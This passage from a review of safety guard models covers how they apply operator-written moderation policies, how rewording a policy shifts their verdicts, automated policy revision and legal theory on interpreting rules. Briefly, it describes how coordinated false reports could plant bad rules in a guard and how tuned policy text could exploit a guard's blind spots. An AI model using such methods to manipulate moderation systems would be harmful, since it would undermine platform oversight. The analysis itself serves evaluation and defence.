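*N* is the number of layers, *s*ₗ and *t*ₗ are the student's and teacher's hidden states in layer *l*, *D* measures the difference between them, and *σ*ₗ is the spread of the teacher's values. Without this term, LPG's accuracy on the GuardSet-X benchmark fell by nearly 20 points. LPG apparently works largely because it learned to reach the same internal state as a model that had just finished reasoning.

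These are the results on the modified DynaBench, with one item at a time on a single data-centre chip:

| Version | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden steps | 68.1% | not reported |
| Ten hidden steps | 72.2% | 0.87 seconds |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4.2 seconds |

The hidden steps give about four fifths of the gain from written reasoning and take about a fifth of the time. The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Using more hidden steps raised accuracy to 73.5% but took 1.34 seconds.

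Across this test and GuardSet-X, LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and 0.75 seconds per item. It was about eleven times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, but took about three times as long as Qwen3-4B answering directly. LPG's lead over other guards comes mostly from GuardSet-X, where it scored 96.9% against 81.7% for the largest DynaGuard. However, its training data included other examples from that benchmark. On PolicyGuardBench, which it had not trained on, its F1 was 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the DynaGuard of the same size and 87.8% for GPT-4o.

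LPG gives auditors only the rule numbers. After training, Li and colleagues discard the parts that reconstruct the summaries. Keeping those parts might let staff read the summaries, but they were trained to match the teacher's text, so they wouldn't necessarily show what led to LPG's verdict.

### Decision models

Decision models don't write any reasoning. Three recent ones take their policies in different forms:

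| Model | What the operator supplies | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-S1 | Content and one or more criteria in plain language | A decision on each criterion |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Content and a policy with one or more categories | A score from 0 to 1 for each category |
| Shieldstral | Text or an image, an instruction and one yes-or-no question | The probability of "yes" |

CoPE-B-S1 is a newer model from Zentropi, which also made CoPE, the text guard trained on contradictory policies. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that the model computes all its answers while processing the input and generates no tokens afterwards. When it is asked several questions at once, its answer to one can affect its answer to another. Zentropi trained it to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning uncertain questions separately where accuracy matters most.

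Its software can also process a fixed policy once and reuse the result for every post. With a 4,000-token policy and a 60-token post, the model then processes only the 60 new tokens each time. This greatly reduces the computation needed for long policies but doesn't improve how well the model reads them.

On Zentropi's own steerability benchmark, CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766, up from 0.634 for the company's previous text model. Zentropi attributes the improvement to training on more areas of safety. It reports 0.622 for Jev, the decision model that made this format popular.

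Ponak and colleagues present PolicyLM-1.7B, made by the moderation-tool company Musubi, as a way to enforce custom rules in live chat. Baseten, which hosts an earlier version, is more cautious in its model card, *PolicyLM-1B*, and recommends short category names with one or two lines of rules each. The policy and the content must together fit into 2,048 tokens.

The card also states that the model "decides mostly from the content itself" and that operators should not expect a verdict to flip when they edit one rule. An operator who deleted Rule 3 therefore couldn't count on this version to start flagging the tower post. The announcement of PolicyLM-1.7B doesn't report whether the larger model responds better to rule edits.

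Shieldstral, Mistral's small guard model, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* adds that the instruction can set the strictness and include a definition of unsafe content. The model outputs a single token, and the score compares how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" for that token, much as ShieldGemma's does. The forum could ask "Does this post explain how to cheat, other than in a report asking the developers for a fix?" But none of the published example questions from Shieldstral's training contains an exception, so a question like this may be harder for it.

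*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that pairs the same text with two similar questions. For example, a text about setting fire to a house while people sleep might be paired with a question about physical violence, where the answer is yes, and another about a related harm, where the answer is no. Like CoPE's contradictory policies, these pairs penalise a model that only detects harm in general. They raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set of unfamiliar categories.

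Mistral's test of adaptability keeps the question fixed and changes the text. For a question about deliberate physical harm, one text describes such harm and another describes a kidnapping, which is labeled "no". The test shows whether a guard can tell similar harms apart, but not whether its verdict on the same text changes when the policy does. Some labels look debatable, since a kidnapping can involve deliberate physical harm.

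On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 94.1% at high reasoning effort, and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. On ordinary text benchmarks, both scored 84.9%. Calvi and colleagues credit the larger guard's lead partly to its reasoning, which can break an unfamiliar policy into familiar parts. Sreedhar and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helps more with custom policies. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also has about seven times as many parameters and received a policy prompt for each category, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from reasoning.

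### Following a policy without giving reasons

Two results show that citing a policy and following it are separate abilities. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports a higher steerability score for CoPE-B-S1, which gives no reasons, than for gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that can reason in writing. LPG cites a rule each time it flags something, but often gives the same verdict after the rule is changed to permit the conduct. The two results come from different tests, and Zentropi has an interest in its own ranking.

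A verdict that changes when an operator edits the policy is better evidence that the guard reads the policy than a rule cited in its reasoning. A guard that judges posts by other means can still learn to cite the rule whose subject best matches each post, but it would have to use the edited text in some way to reliably change its verdict in the right direction across many different edits.

A guard's citation of a rule can help settle an appeal even if the rule didn't cause the verdict. If a forum deletes a post for breaking Rule 1, the user who appeals needs to know whether the post really broke Rule 1, and a moderator can check that by reading both. The cause matters when the operator edits Rule 1 and wants to predict what the guard will do next, because the prediction has to be based on what actually produces its verdicts.

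### Auditing, speed and cost

In October 2026, ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing and combining open safety models. According to Ponak and colleagues, the guide compares models on accuracy on the operator's policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed, and how easily the operator can steer the model as the policy changes. Musubi also makes PolicyLM, so it has an interest in how operators weigh speed. None of these criteria covers whether a guard's stated reasons explain its verdicts, so an operator who needs to know this has to test it separately.

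The main drawback of reasoning is usually the delay. Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds per item when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned first, about 35 times as long. Sreedhar and colleagues measured a much smaller increase, from 0.019 to about 0.051 seconds per item, or to about 0.026 seconds with one sentence of reasoning. They processed many items together on eight chips, which lowers the average time per item. That average is useful for a forum that reviews posts overnight, but not for a live game chat, where players wait for each message to be checked before it appears.

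Ponak writes that the cost of each call depends on the model's size and how much text it generates. Zentropi lists prices of $0.01 per million tokens for CoPE-B-S1 after a free allowance, $0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Suppose a policy and a post total 560 tokens, and a reasoning model writes 300 more at the same price. A million posts would then cost about $5.60 with CoPE-B-S1, $26 with gpt-oss-120b and $2,150 with GPT-5.4. Providers often charge more for generated text than for input, so the real differences may be larger.

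Ponak recommends reasoning guards where staff need justifications, and guards that answer in a single pass where an operator wants to check everything on modest hardware. A few organisations in ROOST's network run both at different stages. The ROOST and Musubi guide covers when to pass an item from a small model to a larger one, how to set the thresholds, and when one model is enough.

Such a combination can produce misleading explanations. If a decision model removes a post and a reasoning guard later writes the explanation for the player, that explanation is at best a second opinion, because the guard didn't make the decision. The operator can avoid this by having the decision model select posts for review and the reasoning guard give the final verdict.

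RePolicy, the guard that chooses its own policies, requests each policy's text from the operator's software, as the model card *RePolicy 4B* describes. The software's log therefore provides a more reliable record, showing exactly which text the guard received but not whether the guard used it.

Operators can also audit models that give no reasons by comparing their scores on matched inputs. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports an audit in which the company Hirundo used 496 pairs of requests, matched except that one in each pair concerned China. On a 100-point scale, a decision model from the AI search company Perplexity rated the China-related requests 16 points more worthy of restriction, while one from OpenAI showed almost no difference. Hirundo sells a fix for this bias, so its figures need independent confirmation. But the method could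 reveal a bias that would be unlikely to appear in a guard's written reasoning.

The same approach can show which rule a verdict depends on. For a policy with 30 rules, an operator can run a guard once on the full policy and once with each rule deleted. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-4B would take about 7.4 seconds to produce those 31 verdicts, slightly less than it needs for one verdict with written reasoning. If deleting Rule 3 changes the verdict on the tower post from "safe" to "violates" and no other deletion changes it, the operator has direct evidence that the exemption decided the case. The method can miss a cause when two rules forbid the same thing, because deleting either one leaves the verdict unchanged.

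## How the wording of a policy changes verdicts

A guard model should change some of its verdicts when a rule is deleted, but not when the rule is reworded and still means the same thing. If rewording does change verdicts, a forum that turns its rules from a paragraph into a list may start removing different posts without meaning to change its standard.

Palla and colleagues, the Spotify group that named policy-as-prompt, treat this as one of five challenges:

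1. **Converting policies to prompts.** The text has to work for people and for a model. Its author can check the model's reading only indirectly, for instance by comparing verdicts with human labels.
2. **Sensitivity to structure and format.** Bullet points, punctuation or phrasing can change the model's output.
3. **Technological determinism.** Platforms may come to prefer simple rules because models apply them more easily, even where a community needs something subtler.
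4. **Changing roles.** Engineers who edit prompts are making policy decisions, and policy authors need to know how models behave.
5. **Accountability.** After a bad verdict, it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model or the combination caused it. It is also hard to decide which small edits deserve a record.

### Spotify's test of six wordings

Palla and colleagues tested how the format of category descriptions affects classification, using 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, labelled with the help of its moderators. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received a description of each category and assigned every request to one category. The researchers tested the original descriptions and five variants: altered punctuation, headings and bullet points, shorter phrasing, wordier phrasing, and plain language for human annotators.

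Accuracy was highest with the version that used headings and bullet points and lowest with the wordy version. Putting the same policy into XML, YAML or JSON also changed accuracy.

Two wordings of a policy can produce different verdicts even when their average accuracy is nearly the same. The version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% and the shorter version 78.97%, a difference well within chance. But their accuracy differed within individual categories, so the model must have judged some of the same requests differently. If a model judges 79 of 100 requests correctly under each of two wordings, its verdicts could differ on as many as 42, because the 21 mistakes under one wording could all be on different requests from the 21 under the other.

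Not all the variants kept the original meaning. The original hate policy covers prompts that "incite" violence or hatred, while the wordy one covers prompts that "have the potential to incite or provoke" them. The wordy rule is broader, so some of the verdicts counted as errors under it could be correct according to its own text.

Larger models were less sensitive to the policy's wording. But even the most capable models were about five points more accurate on hate with the plain-language version than with the bulleted one, although average accuracy was almost the same for both.

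### Measurements on models from 2026

A better test must use rewrites that people agree are equivalent and account for models that change their verdicts even when the input is the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran such a test. They asked general-purpose models to act as guards by reading the record of an AI agent's work and a policy with six rules, then returning "safe" or "unsafe".

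Another model rewrote the policy, and three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and what to do in case of doubt. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point preserved. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times to see how often each model contradicted itself. Their main measure is

excess change = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun.

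The figures below are in percentage points, except for the last column, which gives the rerun rate itself:

| Model | Sentences restructured | Synonyms substituted | Exceptions moved to the front | Changes on reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
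| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

Moving exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. In the game forum's policy, this would mean putting Rule 3, which exempts reports of flaws, at the start instead of after the ban on explaining how to cheat.

Two texts can differ in meaning even when human reviewers unanimously approve them as equivalent. One published example of an equivalent rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent". An employer can authorise the release of a file whose subject never consented, so the two clauses could require different verdicts. However, substituting synonyms changed the fewest verdicts in every model, so this problem doesn't explain the larger effect of moving exceptions.

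Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same six risks. The models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". For every model, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the meaning the same. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". The models respond to the policy's meaning, but its phrasing adds some error.

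GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when the same wording was rerun. The paper still rates it "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of the policy on clear-cut cases. But three of the five kinds of rewrite were meant to be equivalent, and about two thirds of the cases were clear-cut, so about 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of random changes would fall in this group. The 31% is therefore not evidence that wording affected the model. Its 6% change rate on reruns is a separate problem.

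Even irrelevant text in a policy may change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added a version number and review notes, the four smaller models changed 43 of 800 verdicts, 35 of them from "safe" to "unsafe". They didn't subtract rerun noise here, but noise alone would be less likely to produce such a one-sided result.

The model that did best in this table may not be the best choice for an operator with a different policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models to the most sensitive, with an average excess of 6.1 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6 to 0.5. The study included no guard trained to take custom policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE. Training on many differently worded policies might make a guard less sensitive to wording, but that would have to be tested separately.

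### Binocular Labeling

Sensitivity to wording can also help an author find weak spots in a policy. If two versions that should mean the same produce different labels, the posts in dispute may point to a vague phrase. Binocular Labeling, which Chakrabarti and colleagues used to label CoPE's training data, builds on this idea:

1. A person writes the policy.
2. A language model, in their case Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words, with instructions to keep the meaning, style and length. A person tidies up the result.
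3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels a set of posts under the rewritten policy and then labels the same posts under the original.
4. People review only the posts with two different labels and decide which label reads the original more faithfully.
5. They use these posts, and the tool's explanations, to revise the original. The process then starts again with a new paraphrase.

The loop stops when the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9. The F1 calculation treats one set as the correct answers. If each set has 100 flagged posts and 90 appear in both, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. The sets still disagree on 20 posts, so a policy that barely passes can leave many verdicts in dispute.

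Rule 3 of the forum's policy exempts "a post that reports a flaw so that the developers can fix it". Suppose the paraphrase exempts "a post that tells the developers about a bug so that they can repair it". The labels might come out like this:

| Post | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The tower post, which ends "Devs, please fix this before the weekend" | Safe | Safe |
| "Drop your shield on the tower's top rung, crouch, and you're inside the wall. This really needs fixing." | Safe | Violates |

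The second post doesn't address the developers. The paraphrase seems to require that, but the phrase "reports a flaw" in the original doesn't specify who must receive the report. The author might change the rule to "a post that describes a flaw and asks for a fix, whether or not it addresses the developers". Without the disagreement, the forum might have found this gap only when a player appealed.

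A tool may label the sampled posts the same way under two wordings of a policy and still misread what the author meant. Suppose again that "ranked matches" is meant to cover only the forum's own weekend league, but this time the policy doesn't define it. If a paraphrase says "competitive matches", the tool would probably take both phrases to mean the game's public ladder. The labels would agree, so nobody would review the posts, and the policy would pass even though the tool had misread it.

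A guard that ignored the policy would pass too, with an F1 of 1, so the author also needs to test the guard with counterfactual edits to the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way without conferring. The measurement does not fully test this, because it used only one reader, SafetyKit, to read two texts. Another model or a group of moderators might agree less.

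### Letting software revise the policy

When a guard can apply a new policy immediately, writing the policy becomes the slowest step. One of CoPE's developers makes this point in Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* and suggests that AI can also help write policies.

Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (September 2026) introduces software that brings a policy and an operator's labeled data into closer agreement. It has three modes. Policy-only mode generates many revisions of the policy, has CoPE label the data under each, and keeps the revisions whose labels best match the existing ones. Label-only mode treats the policy as correct and proposes changes to labels that conflict with it. Automatic mode alternates between the two until neither brings further improvement.

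On Zentropi's own collection of mature policies, policy-only mode raised F1 by an average of 8.4%, and automatic mode by 11.2%. The company doesn't state whether these are percentage points or relative gains. It also doesn't mention testing the revised policies on posts the software hadn't used to choose them.

That omission matters because the best score among many attempts is partly luck. If 50 revisions were all exactly as good as the original, and each measured F1 had an independent random error of about three points, the best revision would appear nearly seven points better than the original. The apparent gain would be smaller in practice because every revision is tested on the same posts, which makes the errors correlated. Testing on new posts would show how much of the measured gain is real.

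The 11.2% is even harder to interpret because Zentropi scored it on labels that the software had corrected. A program that changed every label to match CoPE's verdicts would reach an F1 of 1 without improving the policy. Zentropi argues that a label is right or wrong only relative to a particular policy text, so old labels go out of date when the text changes. That is often true, but a label can also be the only record of what the policy's owner wanted. If the forum's owner marked a joke about cheating as safe and the policy has no exception for jokes, either the label or the policy needs to change, and the software cannot determine which.

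A sounder test would use new posts that the policy's author has labelled. In *Promptimizer* (2025), a study of tools for building personal comment filters, participants labelled 20 YouTube comments to build a filter and another 100 to test it.

### Rules from reported mistakes

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes that users report instead of a full set of labels, and it leaves the guard itself unchanged. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into broad plain-language rules, such as one allowing professionals in confidential roles to share public information. Where similar cases have received different labels, the system also writes narrower rules for each side of the boundary. For each new case, the system adds at most two relevant rules of each kind to the guard's input.

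A broad rule based on one report could easily be wrong, so the guard doesn't see it until enough evidence supports it. The system counts the cases that support the rule, *s*, and those that contradict it. From these it calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. If no case contradicts the rule, the estimate is

0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

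An uncontradicted rule needs five supporting cases to meet the threshold of 0.55. One case gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. Narrow rules have no such threshold, because they are meant to warn the guard that similar cases received opposite verdicts.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agents, and measured F1 on cases that the system never learned from. These are the averages with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard:

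| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules only, no threshold (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Most of the gain comes from writing down broad rules, and the threshold matters mainly when reports are unreliable. Without the threshold, LiSA scored 0.854 when 20% of reports were wrong. But the errors in this simulation were random. Players who coordinated to report the same kind of post could supply five matching reports and get a false rule accepted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be systematically wrong.

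### Whether the revised text fits only one model

Software that revises a policy until one guard gives the right verdicts may end up compensating for that guard's weaknesses. Suppose a guard tends to overlook exceptions and therefore flags the tower post. The software might find that a much broader Rule 3 solves the problem:

| Wording of Rule 3 | Guard that overlooks exceptions | Careful reader |
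|---|---|---|
| "A post that reports a flaw so that the developers can fix it does not break Rule 1." | Flags the tower post and a plain guide to the exploit | Passes the tower post, flags the guide |
| "No post that mentions a flaw breaks Rule 1." | Passes the tower post, flags the guide | Passes both |

With the new wording, this guard gets both posts right, so its score would improve. But the policy is worse, because a moderator or a better guard applying it would let players publish exploit guides.

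Zentropi describes its output as "better articulated for machine interpretation", and CoPE tests the candidate texts. This is close to the technological determinism that Palla and colleagues worry about, in which the text gradually changes to suit the model.

The usual reply is that the revised policy is still ordinary text, so the forum's owner can read the new Rule 3, see that it permits too much and reject it. A classifier's weights can't be read this way. Reviewing the text works well against changes of meaning like this one, but less well for LiSA, where the effective policy is a growing collection of rules and each case uses a different few.

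Inspection also can't catch an edit that changes the model's verdicts without changing what the policy means to people. In the study by Weng and colleagues, three people agreed that moving an exception left the policy's meaning intact, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still changed about 9% more of its verdicts than it did on reruns. An owner who compared the two texts would have approved the edit. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. This record would let staff trace a shift in verdicts back to an edit, but only after someone had noticed the shift.

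There is little direct evidence on whether a policy tuned to one model works for others. Weng and colleagues compared the cases in which wording changed each model's verdict. For any two models, fewer than 20% of the cases that changed for either one changed for both. Random changes would also produce a small overlap, so this result doesn't prove that each model responds to wording in its own consistent way, but it suggests that a wording that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

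*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches a topic on the web and organises its findings into a policy. Compared with a basic definition, the resulting policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B, so machine-written policies can help more than one model. But if the improvement came mainly from covering more cases, one would expect it with any model, unlike an improvement from adjusting the phrasing to suit a particular guard.

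Kim and colleagues ran LiSA with two guards, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. It improved both, but each guard used rules drawn from its own mistakes. They didn't report swapping the rules, so LiSA also leaves open whether one guard's rules would help another.

An operator could avoid tuning the wording of a policy by relabelling past decisions instead, as in *Case as Judge*. People who want to know the rule would then have to work it out from the examples.

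Binocular Labeling gives one guard two wordings of a policy. An operator who prefers a written policy could test for overfitting by giving the old and new wordings to two different guards and a few moderators, using posts that the software did not use to revise the policy. Suppose, for example, that the revision raises the first guard's F1 from 0.75 to 0.83, while the second guard's stays at 0.74 and the moderators start to disagree with each other. The software has then fitted the text to the first guard, and the operator should expect to rewrite the policy when replacing that guard.

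## Whether applying a policy in this way is interpretation

The makers of these guards say the guards interpret policies. OpenAI writes that gpt-oss-safeguard uses reasoning "to directly interpret" the developer's policy, and Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their training as a route to "true policy interpretation rather than policy memorization". A person who can interpret rules doesn't need to be tested on each new one and can handle posts that the rules' author didn't anticipate. An operator who expects the same of a guard will run fewer tests and keep fewer moderators.

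### The guard as an interpreter

In ordinary speech, people interpret a rule when they work out what it requires in a case it doesn't mention. Guard models do this routinely. None of the rules in DynaGuard's test set appear in its training data, and most of the models that Alloula and colleagues tested applied an invented ban on ball sports without a mistake. Those models could not have learned from ordinary safety labels that a question about tennis practice is unsafe, so they must have used the text of the policy.

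Models can also use an explanation of an unfamiliar term. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2025, too recent for most of the 13 models they tested to have learned about. A short explanation of the term raised the average F1 by 0.06, and explanations taken from other requests did not significantly hurt performance. The explanations covered terms in the requests rather than in the policy, but applying a policy's definition takes a similar skill.

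Operators can't directly observe how a human moderator understands a policy, so they judge a new moderator by whether the verdicts fit the rules, including rules the moderator has just received. They can judge a guard in the same way, even if it doesn't understand the policy as a person does.

### The guard as a filter that text can adjust

The opposing view is that the guard's verdict comes from its safety prior and the policy only shifts the result. In the simplest version, the guard adds the severity of the post to the strictness of the policy, a shortcut that part of CoPE's training data may allow. Such a guard could not enforce both a policy that bans only exploits and one that bans only account sales, because the first requires it to rate exploits as more severe than account sales and the second requires the reverse. Even the first Llama Guard did better than this when it received one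 category at a time.

A more plausible filter has a separate dial for each concept that the model learned in training:

*s* = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*) × *h*ₖ(*c*)

Here *h*ₖ(*c*) measures how strongly the content matches concept *k*, and *w*ₖ(*p*) is the weight that the policy gives that concept. This filter can enforce the ban on ball sports, because "ball sports" is a familiar concept and the policy only has to raise its weight. It can also imitate an exception by giving "asks for a fix" a negative weight. But that weight would also make the filter less likely to flag a post that reports a flaw and offers an account for sale, although Rule 3 of the forum's policy does not exempt such a post from Rule 2. The filter also cannot assign a weight to a concept that exists only in the policy.

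Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, report results consistent with this. They tested nine language models on five toxic-speech data sets, each with its own definition. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and found that models labelled more accurately when their explanations were close to the official definition. When a model got an item wrong without detailed instructions, a better prompt corrected it only 34.8% of the time, and confident mistakes were especially hard to correct. The models still responded to the text, flagging less under narrower definitions and more under broader ones.

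Alloula and colleagues found that worked examples also had little effect. On their multilingual requests, the average F1 was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with correct examples and 0.69 with examples with swapped labels. This is weaker evidence for the filter view, because a careful reader would also discount examples that contradict the definition.

SafePyramid's invented frameworks come closest to distinguishing the two views, because the model has no trained concept for their terms. Even the best models rarely returned the right set of rules for these frameworks, but their scores would be hard to reach without using the definitions at all.

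### Interpretation as a matter of degree

Both sides can accept these results if interpretation comes in degrees and is measured by steerability, the extent to which a guard's verdicts change correctly when the policy changes. Alloula and colleagues found some evidence that steerability is a lasting trait of a model. Models that adapted more to one altered safety definition also tended to adapt more to another, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 on three data sets. Steerable models were not necessarily the most accurate under the usual definition, so an operator can't use ordinary benchmark scores to choose a steerable guard.

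A correlation of 0.6 means that one score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other, and 13 models give only a rough estimate. A single figure also doesn't show differences between subjects, because the same model may follow a rule about tennis but not one about self-harm. It makes more sense to describe how well a guard interprets each kind of policy.

Steerability is also a limited measure of interpretation. Testers can count a changed verdict as correct only if they know the right verdict under both policies, so they choose cases that the text settles. This leaves out the unsettled cases, where lawyers usually do the hard work of interpretation.

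### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of such cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to make rules. He calls the debatable cases outside this core, which share some features with the standard case and lack others, the penumbra.

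Hart writes that in the penumbra, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". He meant a judge, but this applies just as well to a guard model. Logic can't settle the decision, because it only shows what follows once someone has chosen a meaning. A sound choice depends on some idea of what the law ought to achieve. Hart also describes how a judge can avoid choosing, by thinking of a standard vehicle, picking out features such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treating them as the test in every context. By that test, an electric toy car is a vehicle and a bicycle isn't, whatever the purpose of the rule.

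The post about the north tower gives working steps for cheating, so it falls in the core of the forum's Rule 1. It falls in the penumbra of Rule 3, which exempts "a post that reports a flaw so that the developers can fix it". Like a standard report, it describes a flaw and asks for a fix, but it goes to every player and mentions the advantage that the flaw gives them. A guard that tests only for a described flaw and a request to the developers makes the mistake that Hart describes, and would allow any exploit guide that ended by asking the developers for a fix.

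The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same journal that even the core depends on purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what happens if local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008) points out that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so the example challenges the idea that language alone fixes a core. On Fuller's account, the car is an easy case only because the rule would exclude it whether its purpose was quiet or safety.

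Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the passenger slept, but the law seems to be aimed at the other man.

A case like the memorial truck could arise on the forum. Suppose a moderator pins this notice: "Cheaters climb the north tower, drop their shield on the top rung and crouch to get inside the wall. If someone shoots you from there, report them." Read literally, Rule 1 prohibits the notice because it explains how to cheat in a ranked match. Rule 3 doesn't cover it because it doesn't report a flaw for the developers to fix. But a reader who considers Rule 1's purpose would probably keep the notice, since it helps players catch cheats.

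Asking about purpose doesn't settle the case of the tower post, because the two rules serve different purposes. Rule 1 is meant to protect fair matches, and Rule 3 is meant to get flaws repaired. If the developers need a week to repair the wall, leaving the post up serves repair at the expense of fair matches. The policy doesn't rank these aims, so someone has to decide which matters more.

Fuller also complains that Hart treats judging as "a cataloguing procedure", like a library clerk shelving a book, when a judge must also decide what to do about the case. The comparison with a clerk is fair for guards, which only label content. OpenAI lets developers decide how, if at all, to use the guard's conclusions. The operator therefore has the larger responsibility of deciding what to do about the content, although if a forum automatically deletes every flagged post, the guard's label in practice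 determines what happens to it.

### Rules, standards and CoPE's plain meaning

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "Do not sell accounts", settles in advance what counts as a violation. A standard, such as "Do not spoil fair play", leaves more of the decision to whoever applies it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes rigid rules as clear but hard to adapt to new situations, and broad standards as adaptable but likely to cause disagreement. It adds that the value of each depends on the institutions that protect against misreading. Courts have appeals and precedents for this purpose, but a guard model has only the safeguards its operator builds.

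Rule 3 mixes the two. The phrase "a post that reports a flaw" reads like a rule, but to apply "so that the developers can fix it", the reader must judge the post's purpose.

Chakrabarti and colleagues chose rules over standards. They wanted CoPE to follow the "plain meaning" of a policy, so they required an F1 of at least 0.9 between labellings and avoided questions about an author's intentions. In their example, a vague policy prohibits "offensive content about protected groups", while a precise one defines a call for violence and lists the groups it protects. Their argument for precise training policies implies that a vaguer policy leaves more of the verdict to the safety prior. An operator who writes standards is therefore more likely to end up with a filter, even if the guard follows precise rules well.

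Training data made up of clear posts, where the policy's text settles the answer, can't teach a guard how to handle doubtful ones. Suppose two guards agree on every clear post, but on doubtful posts one considers the rule's purpose and the other flags whatever sounds harmful. Both get the same score in training, so the training can't favour either, and a guard's behaviour on doubtful posts depends on the underlying model. Chakrabarti and colleagues say that whether the policies' answers are wise is immaterial to the training. That is reasonable if the aim is obedience to the text, but it means that CoPE isn't trained to recognise when a literal verdict defeats a rule's purpose.

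Some of CoPE's training data was also ambiguous. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that human labellers used their "expert discretion" to settle edge cases. The labels, which are only 0 or 1, don't mark these cases, so the model learned from them as it did from all the others. Training may therefore teach the guard to give a firm answer where the labellers were unsure.

They reply that human moderation works in much the same way. On a large platform, frontline reviewers are "largely not *allowed* to use discretion", because thousands of them have to reach the same decisions. Policy teams write them codes that leave as little as possible to personal judgement. Specialists who know the platform's priorities can consider only a tiny fraction of cases. If a reviewer who follows such a code counts as applying a policy, a guard model that follows one should too.

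Hart's essay offers some support for this. Hart allows that a judge may read a criminal law as an ordinary person would because that is fairer to the accused, even if it sacrifices other values. Choosing plain meaning is then itself a social policy, though possibly a bad one. A forum could make the same choice so that its members can predict what will get their posts removed.

But the comparison with reviewers holds only in part. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that reviewers' codes often include instructions on when to escalate a post for closer review, so the platform still has discretion but leaves it to other staff. CoPE can't escalate a post, because its single output token has no value for that. A reviewer without discretion also knows what a game forum is for and might tell a supervisor that the code requires deleting the moderators' own warning about cheats, whereas a guard that returns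 only 0 or 1 can't report such a problem.

### Language models as readers of law

Judges have begun to ask chatbots what legal words mean. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Research on this practice is relevant to guard models because it covers both cases that the text settles and cases that it leaves open.

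In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulates an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant appears and whether the lower court's decision agrees with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy didn't, while the judges responded to sympathy. Law students had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran call the model "a formalist judge".

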